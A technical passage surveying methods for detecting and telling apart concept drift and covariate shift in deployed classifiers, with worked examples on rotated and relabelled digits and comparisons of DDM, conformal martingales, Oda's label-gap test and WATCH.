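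For the other streams, the researchers had to judge detectors indirectly, for example by the accuracy of a classifier that restarted from scratch after every alarm. This measure favours frequent alarms. On most streams, accuracy rose with the number of alarms, whether or not they matched real changes, until the classifier had too little data left to learn from.

### Why swapped names leave no trace in the images

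No improvement in these tests would let them detect a pure change of labels. Let S be any number computed from n new images, such as a Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap, the classifier's average confidence or the accuracy of an old-against-new classifier. Hold the old images and the trained model fixed, and let A be the set of values that sets off the alarm. If the new images are independent draws, the probability of an alarm is

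$$P_{\text{new}}(S\in A)=\sum_{x_1,\dots,x_n}\mathbf 1\{S(x_1,\dots,x_n)\in A\}\,P_{\text{new}}(x_1)\cdots P_{\text{new}}(x_n)$$

The formula does not include the labelling rule P(Y|X). If P_new(X) equals P_old(X), we can replace every factor on the right with its old value, and the sum becomes P_old(S ∈ A), the probability of an alarm when nothing has changed. A test with a 5% false alarm rate therefore has a 5% chance of raising an alarm after the three names are swapped, however many images it receives. The classifier's own predicted labels don't help, because they are also computed from the images.

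Solozobov checked this on 1.37 million loans, using four common label-free measures based on the applicants' data and the model's scores. Altering the applicants' data changed some of the measures substantially, but altering only the outcomes left all four exactly the same in every time window. The proof already guarantees this second result, so the experiment mainly confirms that no labels had leaked into the measures. Lukats and colleagues faced the same limit when they looked for artificial data to test their detectors. Many standard generators change only the labels, so the researchers had to create two new streams in which the inputs also changed.

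When the inputs and the labelling rule change together, an image monitor can detect the change in the images. Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) therefore count such mixed drift as detectable in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*. If a clinic buys a new X-ray machine in the month that a density guideline changes, the alarm will probably sound, but it would have sounded without the new guideline too. If the clinic keeps its old machine and its usual patients, the monitor gives no warning of the new guideline.

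### Different images with the same scores

Monitors that reduce each image to a few numbers can also miss a change, because two very different collections of images can produce the same numbers. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledged this but speculated that it would be exceedingly unlikely unless someone engineered it. Two papers from 2026 engineered such cases for conformal test martingales, a family of monitors that process examples one at a time.

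A conformal test martingale scores every example and ranks each new score among all the scores so far. If the data have not changed, the rank, expressed as a fraction, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The monitor tracks the capital of an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 and bets that the ranks will be unevenly spread. If the data have not changed, the probability that the capital ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, so a large capital is evidence of a change.

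Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Conformal Blindness*, tested a monitor on artificial pairs of numbers, X and Y. The monitor scored each pair by the probability density of Y given X under the original distribution, so it did use the correct answers. Moving the averages of X and Y from (0, 0) to (20, 10) put the new points far from the old ones but left P(Y|X) unchanged. The ranks stayed even and the capital did not grow. A much smaller move to (2, 2), which did change P(Y|X), drove the capital above 10²⁵⁵.

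The undetected move is a pure covariate shift, the reverse of the name swap. Predictions stayed valid and as precise as before, but the forecaster in this example had the true relationship between X and Y everywhere, including at (20, 10). A trained network lacks this for images unlike those it was trained on, so a similar shift could harm its predictions.

The second construction uses images. In *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales*, Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) trained a simple digit classifier to 92.6% accuracy and used the probability of its top label as the score. A program then replaced each digit in the stream with a random choice from the five handwritten letters with the closest scores. The gambler's capital behaved as it did for real digits, even though every image was now a letter. Letters not matched by score set off the alarm quickly.

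The paper also splits a change into a part that the score can reveal and a part that it hides. Let P be the distribution of digits, T that of ordinary letters and Q* that of the matched letters. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ,

$$D(P\,\|\,T) = D(P\,\|\,Q^*) + D(Q^*\,\|\,T)$$

The first term on the right is the hidden part, and the second is the difference in scores. The hidden part is zero if each image's score is the ratio of its new probability to its old one. Nobody knows that ratio before the change, but an old-against-new classifier estimates it from the new images, which is a good reason to prefer this classifier when images are plentiful.

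Such a careful match between letters and digits is unlikely to occur naturally, but these monitors can miss ordinary changes too. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) ran 50 martingales on data in which the mix of classes changed enough to reduce accuracy by more than 10%, and only a small fraction of them detected the change. If the change came before monitoring began, the capital did not grow, because the monitor had no earlier data to compare with.

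### Counting errors

When correct labels do arrive, the engineer can watch the classifier's error rate directly. The Drift Detection Method (DDM), from Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, needs to know only whether each prediction was right. After i images, let p_i be the share of errors so far. Its standard deviation, which measures how much an error rate based on i images varies by chance, is

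$$s_i=\sqrt{\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{i}}$$

DDM stores the values p_min and s_min from the moment when p_i + s_i was lowest. It issues a warning when

$$p_i+s_i\ \ge\ p_{\min}+2s_{\min}$$

and an alarm when

$$p_i+s_i\ \ge\ p_{\min}+3s_{\min}$$

After an alarm, it trains a new model on the examples that arrived since the warning.

Suppose a digit classifier's running error rate reaches its low of p_min = 0.05 after 1,000 images. Then s_min = √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0069, which puts the warning level at about 0.064 and the alarm level at about 0.071. The scanner then slips and tilts the digits, and the error rate on new images jumps to 30%. If errors arrive at exactly that rate, the warning comes after about 28 tilted digits and the alarm after about 56.

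If the scanner stays straight and a swap of names raises the error rate to 30% instead, the same calculation puts the alarm at about 56 images. DDM receives a 1 for each error and a 0 for each correct answer. If both changes produce independent errors with a probability of 0.3, the two sequences have the same distribution, and so does every statistic computed from them. The proof for images also applies to errors.

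DDM's response, like the replacement method of Ashrafee and colleagues, suits the name swap better than the rotation. After the rotation, DDM discards 1,000 usable upright digits and trains a new model on about 28 tilted ones.

DDM works well on the kind of change that image monitors cannot detect. In one of its original tests, points were spread evenly over a square and the two class labels were then swapped, which changes P(Y|X) but not P(X). A neural network that kept learning ended with an error rate of 48.9% without DDM and 1.9% with it. On census data collected at a single point in time, where the researchers expected no drift, DDM raised no alarm.

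DDM reacts more slowly after a long stable period, because p_i averages over every image since the start. If the error rate had stayed at 5% for 100,000 images before the jump to 30%, the alarm would take about 550 images instead of 56. *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) presents ADWIN, which adjusts the length of its window of recent data to the rate of change in that data. The window grows while the data look stable. When a statistical test detects a difference between the older and newer parts, ADWIN drops the older part. ADWIN's rates of false alarms and misses have mathematical limits. If it monitors errors, though, it cannot tell the rotation from the name swap any better than DDM can.

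An error monitor has the advantage of ignoring changes that don't affect accuracy. If the classifier reads slightly tilted digits correctly, the error rate stays low and the monitor raises no alarm. But the labelling rule can change while the error rate stays the same. For example, a new guideline might make 20 right answers wrong and 20 wrong answers right. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *One or two things we know about concept drift*, call the connection between a model's loss and actual drift "rather vague", because it depends on the type of model and the details of the drift. They therefore consider error-based methods generally unsuitable for monitoring the data themselves.

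### Estimating accuracy without labels

Some methods try to get the benefit of an error monitor without waiting for labels. To see what they have to assume, write the accuracy of a classifier f on the new data as

$$A_{\text{new}}=\sum_x P_{\text{new}}(X=x)\;P_{\text{new}}\big(Y=f(x)\mid X=x\big)$$

Unlabelled images provide information about only the first factor. The second factor is the labelling rule evaluated at the classifier's answer, and every label-free estimate depends on an assumption about it.

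Average thresholded confidence estimates a classifier's accuracy on new images from the classifier's own confidence. The engineer first uses labelled images from before the change to find a confidence threshold where the share of images above it equals the classifier's accuracy on those images. If the classifier is right on 950 of 1,000 old images, the threshold is set so that 950 of them exceed it. If only 700 of 1,000 new images exceed it, the estimated accuracy is 70%. The method assumes that the share of images below the threshold still equals the share of errors after the change.

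This assumption could hold approximately for tilted digits if the classifier becomes less confident as it makes more errors. If it makes many errors with high confidence, as happened with the randomly posed objects that Alcorn and colleagues rendered, the assumption fails and the estimate is too high. The name swap doesn't change the images or confidences, so the estimate stays at 95% while the true accuracy drops to about 67%.

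Another option is to train a second model to predict the classifier's errors. Solozobov describes a method of this kind by Amoukou and colleagues, which raises an alarm when the predicted errors increase. The second model learns from old labels, so its predictions apply to new images only if the same kinds of image still lead to the same errors. A new labelling rule changes which images the classifier gets wrong. An unfamiliar angle can also make the predictions unreliable, because the second model may be no more reliable on tilted digits than the classifier is.

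Detectron looks for harmful covariate shift by testing how firmly the old data determine a classifier's answers on new images. It trains additional classifiers to agree with the deployed one on the old training images but disagree with it on the new ones. If they disagree more often on the new images than similar classifiers can on held-out old images, Detectron raises an alarm. Training on upright digits doesn't determine how a classifier labels tilted ones, so the additional classifiers should easily disagree on tilted digits and trigger the alarm, even if the deployed classifier labels them correctly.

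Detectron assumes that the labelling rule has not changed. After the name swap, the new images are no different from the held-out ones, so disagreement is no easier to produce on the new images. The method therefore does not detect that more than a quarter of the classifier's previously correct answers are now wrong.

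## Tests that use labelled samples to separate the two kinds of change

An engineer who has the old labelled images and labels for a few thousand new ones can check whether similar images carry the same labels in both datasets. The Drift Detection Method (DDM) cannot make this comparison because it records only whether each prediction was right.

### Swapping the models

An obvious test is to train one classifier on each dataset and then exchange them. If the labelling rule has not changed, each classifier should also do well on the other's data. Sun, Zhang and Watkins (2025), in *Quantifying Data Similarity Using Cross Learning*, build a Cross-Learning Score on this idea. If e(A→B) is the error rate on dataset B of a classifier trained on dataset A, the score is

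$$\text{CLS}=\tfrac12\big[e(\text{old}\to\text{new})-e(\text{new}\to\text{new})\big]+\tfrac12\big[e(\text{new}\to\text{old})-e(\text{old}\to\text{old})\big]$$

Each bracketed term compares a classifier trained on the other dataset with one trained on the dataset being tested. The second classifier is tested on held-out images. A score near zero suggests that the two datasets follow the same labelling rule.

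The score detects the three swapped names, but it can be just as high for the tilted digits, whose labels have not changed. With the swapped names, the old classifier mislabels 30% of the new images, a new classifier mislabels 30% of the old ones, and neither makes errors on its own data, so the score is 0.30. With the tilted digits, the old classifier also mislabels 30% of the new images, and a classifier trained only on tilted digits might well mislabel 30% of the upright ones. The score would again be 0.30.

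The problem would remain even with perfect training. Sun and colleagues define the exact score through the best possible classifier for each dataset. Any function that reads every upright digit correctly is a best classifier for the old data, whatever it does with tilted digits, so the exact score has no single value when the two datasets' inputs don't overlap. Their proofs cover cases where this difficulty doesn't arise. In the simplest, there are two classes with a straight boundary between them, and both datasets draw their inputs from the same bell-shaped distribution. As the noise in the labels vanishes, the score approaches θ/π, where θ is the angle between the old and new boundaries, so boundaries at right angles give 0.5. No input is unfamiliar to a borrowed classifier in this case, so its errors can come only from the change of rule.

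In Oda's test on artificial data with two measurements per example, the swap score rose from 0.001 to 0.346 as the two sets of inputs moved apart, even though the labelling rule stayed fixed. The score still shows whether the old classifier will work on the new images without changes, but not why it might fail.

### Predicting which dataset an example came from

Oda's alternative applies classifiers only to data like their training data. The engineer mixes equal numbers of old and new examples and records the origin of each as Z. One classifier predicts Z from the image alone, and a second predicts it from the image and its label. If the label improves the prediction, similar images must carry different labels in the two datasets.

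The measure of success is the log loss, −ln p, where p is the probability that the classifier gave to the correct dataset. A classifier that can only toss a coin has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.693, and one that is certain and right has a loss of 0. If H is the lowest average loss that any classifier could reach, the quantity of interest is

$$I(Z;Y\mid X)=H(Z\mid X)-H(Z\mid X,Y)$$

The left-hand side, called conditional mutual information, is how much the label Y adds to our knowledge of Z once we know the image X. The engineer estimates it by subtracting the second classifier's loss from the first's, on examples not used to train either classifier.

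Swapping the three names leaves the images unchanged, so the first classifier can't tell old from new and has a loss of 0.693. The label doesn't help the second classifier with the seven digits that kept their names, so its loss on those is also 0.693. For the other three digits, the label shows whether a picture is old or new (a 3 labelled "3" is old, and a 3 labelled "5" is new), so the loss is 0. The second classifier's average loss is therefore 0.7 × 0.693 = 0.485, and the gap is 0.693 − 0.485 = 0.208.

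Dividing the gap by ln 2 gives 0.30, the share of images with a new label. Oda proves that this works whenever the two datasets have the same distribution of images and every image has exactly one correct label in each. The method fails for the gradual version of the swap. Halfway through, 15% of the images have a new label, but the gap is only about 0.065, or 9% of ln 2. The gap is too small because a picture of a 3 labelled "3" could now come from either dataset, so the second classifier can no longer reliably identify it as old.

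When no one could mistake the rotated digits for upright ones, the first classifier already identifies every image's dataset from the picture, so both losses are zero and the gap is too. Oda proves that the exact gap is zero under any pure covariate shift, however large.

The first classifier's loss is also informative by itself. The amount by which it falls below 0.693 is I(Z;X), which measures how easily the images reveal their dataset, and the two measures add up:

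$$I(Z;X,Y)=I(Z;X)+I(Z;Y\mid X)$$

We can call the first term separability. Divided by ln 2, it ranges from 0 for the swapped names to 1 for the fully distinguishable rotation.

This subtraction has an earlier form. Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022), in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*, also train one dataset classifier on images and another on images with labels, but use the results to estimate Kullback–Leibler divergences:

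$$D_{Y\mid X}=D_{X,Y}-D_{X}$$

Polo and colleagues also compute a p-value by fitting a model of the labelling rule, replacing the new labels with random draws from that model many times, and counting how often the random labels produce a difference as large as the real one. The false alarm rate is correct only if the fitted model is close to the true labelling rule. They also assume that the old dataset could have produced every new example. Tilted digits that can be perfectly distinguished from the old ones break this assumption and make both terms on the right of the equation infinite, so their difference is undefined. Oda's version is always defined, but it can return an uninformative zero.

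### How accurate the gap is

Real classifiers don't reach the lowest possible loss. If the first exceeds it by ε₁ and the second by ε₂, the measured gap is

$$\text{measured gap}=I(Z;Y\mid X)+\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_2$$

Neither excess can be negative, so the measured gap can be too large by at most ε₁ and too small by at most ε₂. Improving the classifier that sees only images therefore helps prevent false alarms, while improving the other classifier helps prevent missed changes.

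Oda built a case in which a weak first classifier causes a false alarm. One dataset was more spread out than the other, which a linear classifier can't detect, and the label happened to indicate how far out each point lay. The second classifier used the label to detect the difference in spread, so the measured gap was 0.024 although the true gap was zero. With a more flexible pair of classifiers, the measured gap fell to −0.003. A similar error could occur with digits if nines become more common and the first classifier can't recognise a nine. It would miss the change in the class mix, while the second classifier would detect it from the labels, and the result would look like concept drift.

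The opposite error was more common in Oda's experiments. Undertrained classifiers usually shrank the gap, so a small gap does not rule out a modest change. On CIFAR-10H, a set of photographs with labels from many people, the test detected random errors in 10% of the labels but missed real differences between groups of annotators, such as fast and slow ones, because they were too small. Each photograph should also appear in only one of the two datasets, because the classifiers can memorise one copy and then misjudge the other. When people have labelled the same images twice, as the five radiologists did with the 104 mammogram examinations, counting the disagreements is simpler.

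These tests will always need assumptions, however they are refined. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) proves that, if images vary continuously, a test that stays within its stated false alarm rate for every possible pair of distributions can't detect any change in P(Y|X) more often than that rate. The proof builds on a similar result in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2018). Roughly, the reason is that a single, sufficiently erratic labelling rule could have produced both sets of labels. A useful test therefore needs the earlier assumption that similar images deserve similar labels. Oda's test relies on this assumption when it requires both classifiers to come close to their lowest possible losses.

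Under such assumptions, Oda's test did well on 202 pairs of datasets, some artificial and others built from electricity-market and forest-cover records. Oda scored ten measures by the probability that each ranks a random pair with concept drift above a random pair with only covariate shift. Distances between the inputs scored 0.0 because they always ranked the covariate shift higher. The swap score got about 0.8, and Oda's test got 1.0. A method that compares each example with its nearest neighbours also got 1.0, but in a separate experiment it began to fail once each example had 64 measurements. Oda's test still worked at 128 measurements, and at 256 with a different type of classifier.

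The labels must come from outside the images. Oda (2026), in *A Shared Encoder Is Not a Shared Task*, considers replacing them with a network's own predictions, known as pseudo-labels. If g(x) is the predicted label, then

$$I(Z;g(X)\mid X)=0$$

because anyone who has the image can already compute g(x), so it adds nothing about the dataset. The same holds for a much better model that labels the images for the engineer, as long as it applies one fixed function to the pixels. Labels from human readers, or an outcome such as a later biopsy, don't have this limitation.

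### Rotated images through a frozen encoder

An engineer would probably run the test on embeddings, since small classifiers learn more easily from a few hundred numbers than from raw pixels. A common design has one shared encoder, frozen after training, and a small classifier, or head, for each dataset. Exchanging the heads gives a deep version of the swap score, and an engineer might hope that the shared encoder makes this score less sensitive to rotation.

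Oda trained an encoder on upright MNIST digits, froze it, and rotated the digits without changing their labels. The swap score rose from 0.02 to 0.15 at 30 degrees and 0.80 at 90 degrees. When Oda permuted the class names instead, the score was close to the share of relabelled images, so permuting the names of eight digits would also give about 0.80. As a share of ln 2, the gap between the two dataset classifiers stayed between −0.013 and 0.012 at every angle, but it increased when the names changed.

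Oda repeated the experiment on small photographs from 50 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, using two pretrained encoders, DINOv2 and a ViT-B/16 vision transformer trained on ImageNet-21k. The gaps are again given as fractions of ln 2.

| | ViT-B/16 | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Swap score, no change | 0.0005 | −0.001 |
| Swap score, rotated by 15 to 90° | 0.065 to 0.179 | 0.068 to 0.272 |
| Gap, rotated by 15 to 90° | within ±0.001 | within ±0.002 |
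| Gap, 20% of images relabelled | 0.149 | 0.080 |
| Gap, 50% relabelled | 0.371 | 0.242 |
| Gap, all relabelled | 0.780 | 0.524 |

The gaps in the last three rows should be 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0, but the measured gaps are 20 to 60% too small. Oda attributes this to the limited capacity of the two dataset classifiers. The measured gaps still distinguish relabelling from rotation, which the swap score does not.

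The rule that connects embeddings to labels can change even when the rule that connects images to labels has not. The gap would then be positive, and a test that uses embeddings would wrongly indicate concept drift. To rule this out, Oda assumes that a single function from embeddings to labels is correct for both datasets. The near-zero gaps are consistent with that assumption, but there is another possible explanation for the gaps on some of the rotations.

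### When a gap of zero is uninformative

The second classifier's loss can't fall below zero, so the gap can't exceed the first classifier's loss. If the images alone reveal their dataset, there is nothing left for the labels to add, whether or not they have changed. For the digits, the exact losses are:

| Change | Loss from image | Loss from image and label | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
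| Three names swapped | 0.693 | 0.485 | 0.208 |
| All digits tilted, fully distinguishable | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All digits tilted and three names swapped | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The test can't distinguish the last two rows, because the old data don't determine the label of a tilted digit.

Between the extremes, we can calculate how much of a change would remain visible. Suppose that a share ρ of the images has a new label, and that these images are as easy to assign to a dataset as the rest. Their labels reduce the second classifier's loss to zero, while the other images keep the first classifier's loss, so

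$$\text{gap}=\rho\times H(Z\mid X)$$

In the ViT-B/16 experiment, separability was about 0.99 for rotations between 15 and 60 degrees, so relabelling 30% of the images would have produced a gap of only 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.003. The observed gaps, up to 0.001 in either direction, are too close to 0.003 to be good evidence that the labels kept their meaning. At 90 degrees separability was 0.48, and the same relabelling would have produced a gap of about 0.16, so the near-zero gap observed there is stronger evidence. However, 0.48 is a minimum, because a better classifier might separate the two sets of images more fully.

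Oda acknowledges the problem and says the gap is partly "protected by vacuity" in the rotation experiments. Separability was higher at the smaller angles because of resampling. Rotating an image by 15 degrees requires recalculating every pixel, which leaves traces a classifier can detect, while a 90-degree rotation only moves pixels to new positions.

Oda's monitor for data streams can therefore return a third result, "incomparable", besides "real" and "virtual". It does so when separability exceeds 0.9, a threshold that is a design choice, and the engineer should then collect more data or choose a new reference set. Without this third result, the monitor would classify the last row of the table as virtual drift, and an engineer might keep 300 wrong labels in every 1,000.

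Knowing the transformation may restore the comparison. This is an inference from the formulas, not an experimental result. If the scanner slipped by 30 degrees, the engineer can rotate the new images back and run the test on the straightened digits. The images should then overlap with the old ones, and a swap of three names would again produce a gap of about 0.208. The test now examines the equation

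$$P_{\text{new}}(Y\mid X=T(x))=P_{\text{old}}(Y\mid X=x)$$

where T is the rotation. In words, a tilted digit gets the label that its upright version used to get. This is usually what the engineer wants to know, but it is a different claim from saying that P(Y|X) stayed the same for tilted images.

Some care is needed with the details:

- The engineer should choose the angle from the images alone, for example by finding the one at which the first classifier's loss comes closest to 0.693. Choosing the angle with the smallest gap could hide a real change. In a collection of only 6s and 9s, a half-turn would make swapped names appear to agree.
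- Rotating an image twice blurs it slightly, so the old images should also go through a rotation and back. Otherwise the first classifier may detect the blur.
- If separability stays high after the correction, the datasets are still incomparable.

Nobody can reverse blur exactly, so the engineer can instead apply the same blur to the old images and keep their labels. If the two datasets had the same mix of images before blurring, a remaining gap between them suggests that the labelling rule has changed. This test will also miss the change where the blur has removed the evidence for a label.

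Even a successful comparison needs interpretation, for example when the images have been rotated by 180 degrees. Suppose annotators label digits by how they look, so an upside-down 9 gets the label "6" and an upside-down 6 gets "9". After the engineer turns the images upright, a fifth of them have labels that conflict with the old ones, and the gap is 0.2 × 0.693 = 0.139. The annotators may still be reading digits the way they always did, so whether their labels count as changed depends, as before, on the task.

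### A benchmark on data streams

Oda compared the monitor with several drift detectors on four kinds of artificial stream, with ten runs of each. In two kinds, called SEA and STAGGER, the labelling rule changed after 10,000 of 20,000 examples. In the third, only the inputs changed, and in the fourth, nothing changed. The table gives the results for four of the methods at their default settings.

| Detector | False alarms | Missed changes | Correct type | Delay in examples |
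|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN, on errors | 0.18 | 0.60 of SEA changes | 0.5 | 56–5,320 |
| DDM, on errors | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 21–660 |
| D3, on inputs | 0.00 | all changes of rule | 0.5 | 1,000 |
| Oda's monitor | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.0 | 500–1,650 |

The "correct type" column needs some caution because the first three detectors don't report a type. Oda treats every alarm from an error counter as indicating real drift and every alarm from D3 as indicating virtual drift.

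The paper also gives two false alarm rates for DDM, 80% of the stationary runs in the text and 0.65 in the table. Both are probably right, with the table covering all 40 runs. The ten stationary runs could yield only multiples of 0.1, so ADWIN's 0.18 must come from a larger set, and it matches 7 of 40. DDM's 0.65 would then be 26 of 40, made up of 8 stationary runs and 18 of the 30 runs with a change, where the alarm came before the change. A rate of 60% in those 30 runs is plausible, because they contained only half as many stable examples in which a false alarm could occur.

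Oda's monitor made no errors in 40 runs, but its true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%. The streams were also tabular data rather than images, and the covariate shifts were moderate. Moving the "incomparable" threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 or 0.95 changed no decisions, so the benchmark did not really test that verdict. A shift as severe as the 15-degree rotation of photographs would have tested it.

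On the insect wingbeat data from Souza and colleagues, the monitor detected changes in both the inputs and the labelling rule at each documented temperature change. It also measured gaps of at most 0.03 between three separate periods, which were those in which the same conditions had returned.

When labels arrived 1,000 or 2,000 examples late, the monitor detected real drift exactly that much later, but it detected virtual drift no later than before. Oda also measured how many labels a correct diagnosis saves, which is relevant to deciding when to retrain.

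All three papers on this test are 2026 preprints by Oda alone, who also chose the benchmarks and ran the competing methods. Readers can check the formulas by hand, but other researchers need to reproduce the perfect scores, preferably on images whose labelling rule really changed.

### Splitting a loss of accuracy

A gap of 0.208 shows that labels changed, but not how much accuracy the classifier lost as a result. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide the loss of accuracy itself into parts. They compare the old and new labelling rules only on images that both datasets contain. To do this, they define a shared distribution S, which gives an image x the density

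$$s(x)\propto\frac{p_{\text{old}}(x)\,p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)+p_{\text{new}}(x)}$$

The test weights the old and new images to emphasise the kinds that are common in both datasets. The weights come from a classifier that predicts which dataset an image came from. An image counts more when the classifier assigns a higher probability that it came from the other dataset.

Let R_old(x) be the deployed classifier's expected error on image x under the old labelling rule, and R_new(x) its expected error under the new one. The increase in error is then the sum of three terms:

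$$\big(\mathbb E_S[R_{\text{old}}]-\mathbb E_{\text{old}}[R_{\text{old}}]\big)+\mathbb E_S[R_{\text{new}}-R_{\text{old}}]+\big(\mathbb E_{\text{new}}[R_{\text{new}}]-\mathbb E_S[R_{\text{new}}]\big)$$

The first term is the drop in performance caused by difficult images of the kind already in the old data becoming more common. The second is the drop caused by the changed labelling rule, and the third is the drop caused by images that were rare or absent before.

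For the three swapped names, the terms are 0, 30 and 0 percentage points. Suppose instead that the names stay the same, half of the new digits are tilted, and the classifier misreads 60% of the tilted ones. Accuracy again falls by 30 points, but the terms are 0, 0 and 30. If all the digits are tilted and none resembles an upright one, there is no shared distribution, and Cai and colleagues say the method is not valid. A smaller problem remains when the overlap is partial, because the third term uses the new labelling rule. If annotators changed the names of tilted digits only, the method would count the resulting errors as caused by unfamiliar images.

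Cai and colleagues tested the method on census records and satellite photographs. The table gives their estimates in percentage points.

| Case | More difficult familiar examples | Changed labelling rule | Unfamiliar examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, West Virginia to Maryland | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| Employment, from people up to 25 to all ages | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| Satellite photographs, ordinary training | 2.8 | 0.0 | 4.6 |
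| Satellite photographs, DANN training | 0.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |

In the first case, the researchers had deliberately left education out of the inputs. People in Maryland tend to have more education than people in West Virginia, so the same inputs implied a different chance of having a job in each state. Education was a hidden context in Widmer and Kubat's sense. When the researchers added it to the inputs and retrained on West Virginia, accuracy in Maryland rose from 61% to 70%.

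The satellite results are more instructive for image classifiers. The networks learned to identify the use of land or buildings from photographs taken before 2013, and were tested on photographs from 2016 onwards. DANN, a training method that makes the embeddings of old and new images hard to tell apart, reduced the two terms for changed images, as intended. But a term of 5.3 points for a changed labelling rule appeared, and the total loss was nearly the same. The two rows used the same photographs and labels and differed only in the embedding, because Cai and colleagues used each network's own embedding as X. A report of "concept drift" from this method can therefore result from the network's embedding rather than from a change in the labels.

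The middle term also measures harm rather than change. Like an error count, it doesn't detect a new guideline that corrects as many of the classifier's answers as it makes wrong, whereas Oda's gap would be positive. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) raise a related objection to averages in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*. In their example, a hospital model is 85% accurate at one site and 83% at another, but this small difference could hide a serious decline for one group of patients. Their method tests whether any sufficiently large subgroup has lost more than a chosen amount of accuracy because of changed inputs or because of a changed labelling rule. For the swapped names, it could identify the three affected digits.

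### Weighted martingales

The methods so far compare two batches. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) instead processes labelled examples one at a time, using conformal test martingales, the monitors that track an imaginary gambler's capital. An ordinary conformal test martingale raises an alarm after any change in the data, even a harmless one. *WATCH* adds weights so it can adjust to mild covariate shift.

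It runs two monitors in parallel. The first sees only the images. The second also uses the labels and scores each example by v, which is 1 minus the probability that the deployed classifier gave to the correct label. When the first monitor detects a change, the second begins to weight the old examples so that together they resemble the new ones. The rank of a new example's score v becomes

$$p=\sum_i w_i\big[\mathbf 1\{v_i>v\}+u\,\mathbf 1\{v_i=v\}\big]$$

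where the sum runs over the old examples and the new one, the weights w_i add up to 1, and u is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. Each weight is proportional to an estimate of how much more common that kind of image has become.

Suppose sloping digits are harder to read and their share rises from 10% to 40%. Without weights, the new scores look unusually high, so the gambler wins and the test raises an alarm. Weighting makes each old sloping digit count four times as much and each old upright one two-thirds as much, so the new scores look normal and the test raises no alarm.

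If the second monitor raises an alarm despite the weights, either the labelling rule has changed or the weights can't account for the new images. WATCH uses the first monitor to choose between these explanations:

| Image monitor | Weighted monitor | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| change detected | no alarm | mild covariate shift |
| change detected | alarm | extreme covariate shift |
| no change detected | alarm | concept drift |

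The swapped names fall in the last row and a severe rotation in the second. A rotation combined with swapped names also falls in the second row, so WATCH would raise an alarm but attribute it only to the rotation. Oda's monitor has the opposite bias, because it reports real drift whenever the gap is large enough, even if the images have changed too. If a clinic replaced its X-ray machine in the same month that a new density guideline took effect, WATCH would tend to attribute the change to the machine. Oda's monitor would attribute it to the guideline, or report "incomparable" if the new images no longer resembled the old ones.

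Prinster and colleagues mixed clean CIFAR-10 photographs with brightened ones. When more than half were clean and the rest only slightly brighter, the ordinary martingale raised an alarm and the weighted one did not. When 70% of the images had the strongest brightness change, both raised an alarm. Across many kinds of corruption on MNIST, the weighted martingale averaged 7.3 unnecessary alarms, compared with 25.4 for the ordinary one, and detected a harmful change after 156 images instead of 285. It missed slightly more changes, an average of 2.9 compared with 2.4.

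These image experiments involved only corruption. The researchers tested the diagnosis of concept drift on tabular data, such as a medical spending survey in which they altered the outcomes. In these tests, WATCH correctly identified a mild covariate shift, an extreme one and a changed rule. It also detected changed rules more than three times as fast as the sequential test from *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*.

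WATCH's limit on false alarms is guaranteed only if the labelling rule is unchanged and the estimated weights are exactly right. The version in use compares every new example with the same fixed set of old ones, so the guarantee also strictly requires that set to be large enough to represent the old scores perfectly. The fifth version of the paper corrects a theorem that had omitted another condition, which is that new data may depend on which examples came before but not on their order. Pure covariate shift always satisfies this condition.

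Oda rebuilt WATCH and ran it on the artificial streams. It detected pronounced changes much faster than Oda's own monitor, finding those in STAGGER within 34 to 51 examples, while the monitor needed at least 500 for any change. But WATCH missed three of the five SEA changes, and on two of five stationary streams it raised false alarms at every threshold tried. Oda's version may not match the original's performance, and the benchmark's scoring did not count adjusting to mild shifts, which is one of WATCH's main purposes.

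## Repairing a classifier when the old labels still hold

After a label-preserving change, the old labelled images are still usable. If the new images are tilted, for example, a program can often tilt the old ones to match, or straighten the new ones, in a fraction of a second per image.

The repair may therefore need no new labels, but checking it requires some, because the simulated tilt may not match the real one. A small sample is enough for this check. If the true accuracy is 95%, the accuracy measured on 400 labelled new images will usually be within about 2 points of it.

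### Correcting the images first

If the scanner has slipped by 30 degrees, the easiest repair is to straighten it. The next easiest is to add a preprocessing step that rotates every image back before classification. Neither repair changes the classifier, so it keeps its accuracy on upright digits.

The correction doesn't have to be exact, because a remaining tilt of a few degrees should reduce accuracy only slightly. But it can't recover anything the tilted scanner cut off at the corners. The engineer also needs to know which images to rotate. If one scanner in five is crooked and the files don't record which scanner produced them, rotating every image would straighten a fifth of them and tilt the rest.

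### Reweighting the old images

Importance weighting leaves the images alone and changes how much each old one counts in training. If the labelling rule is unchanged, the expected penalty on new data equals a weighted average over old data:

$$\mathbb E_{\text{new}}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]=\mathbb E_{\text{old}}\left[\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}\,\ell(f(x),y)\right]$$

This holds only if the old data could have produced every new image. Suppose that digits come at three angles, in these shares:

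| Tilt | Old images | New images | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 80% | 20% | 0.25 |
| 15° | 20% | 40% | 2 |
| 30° | 0% | 40% | undefined |

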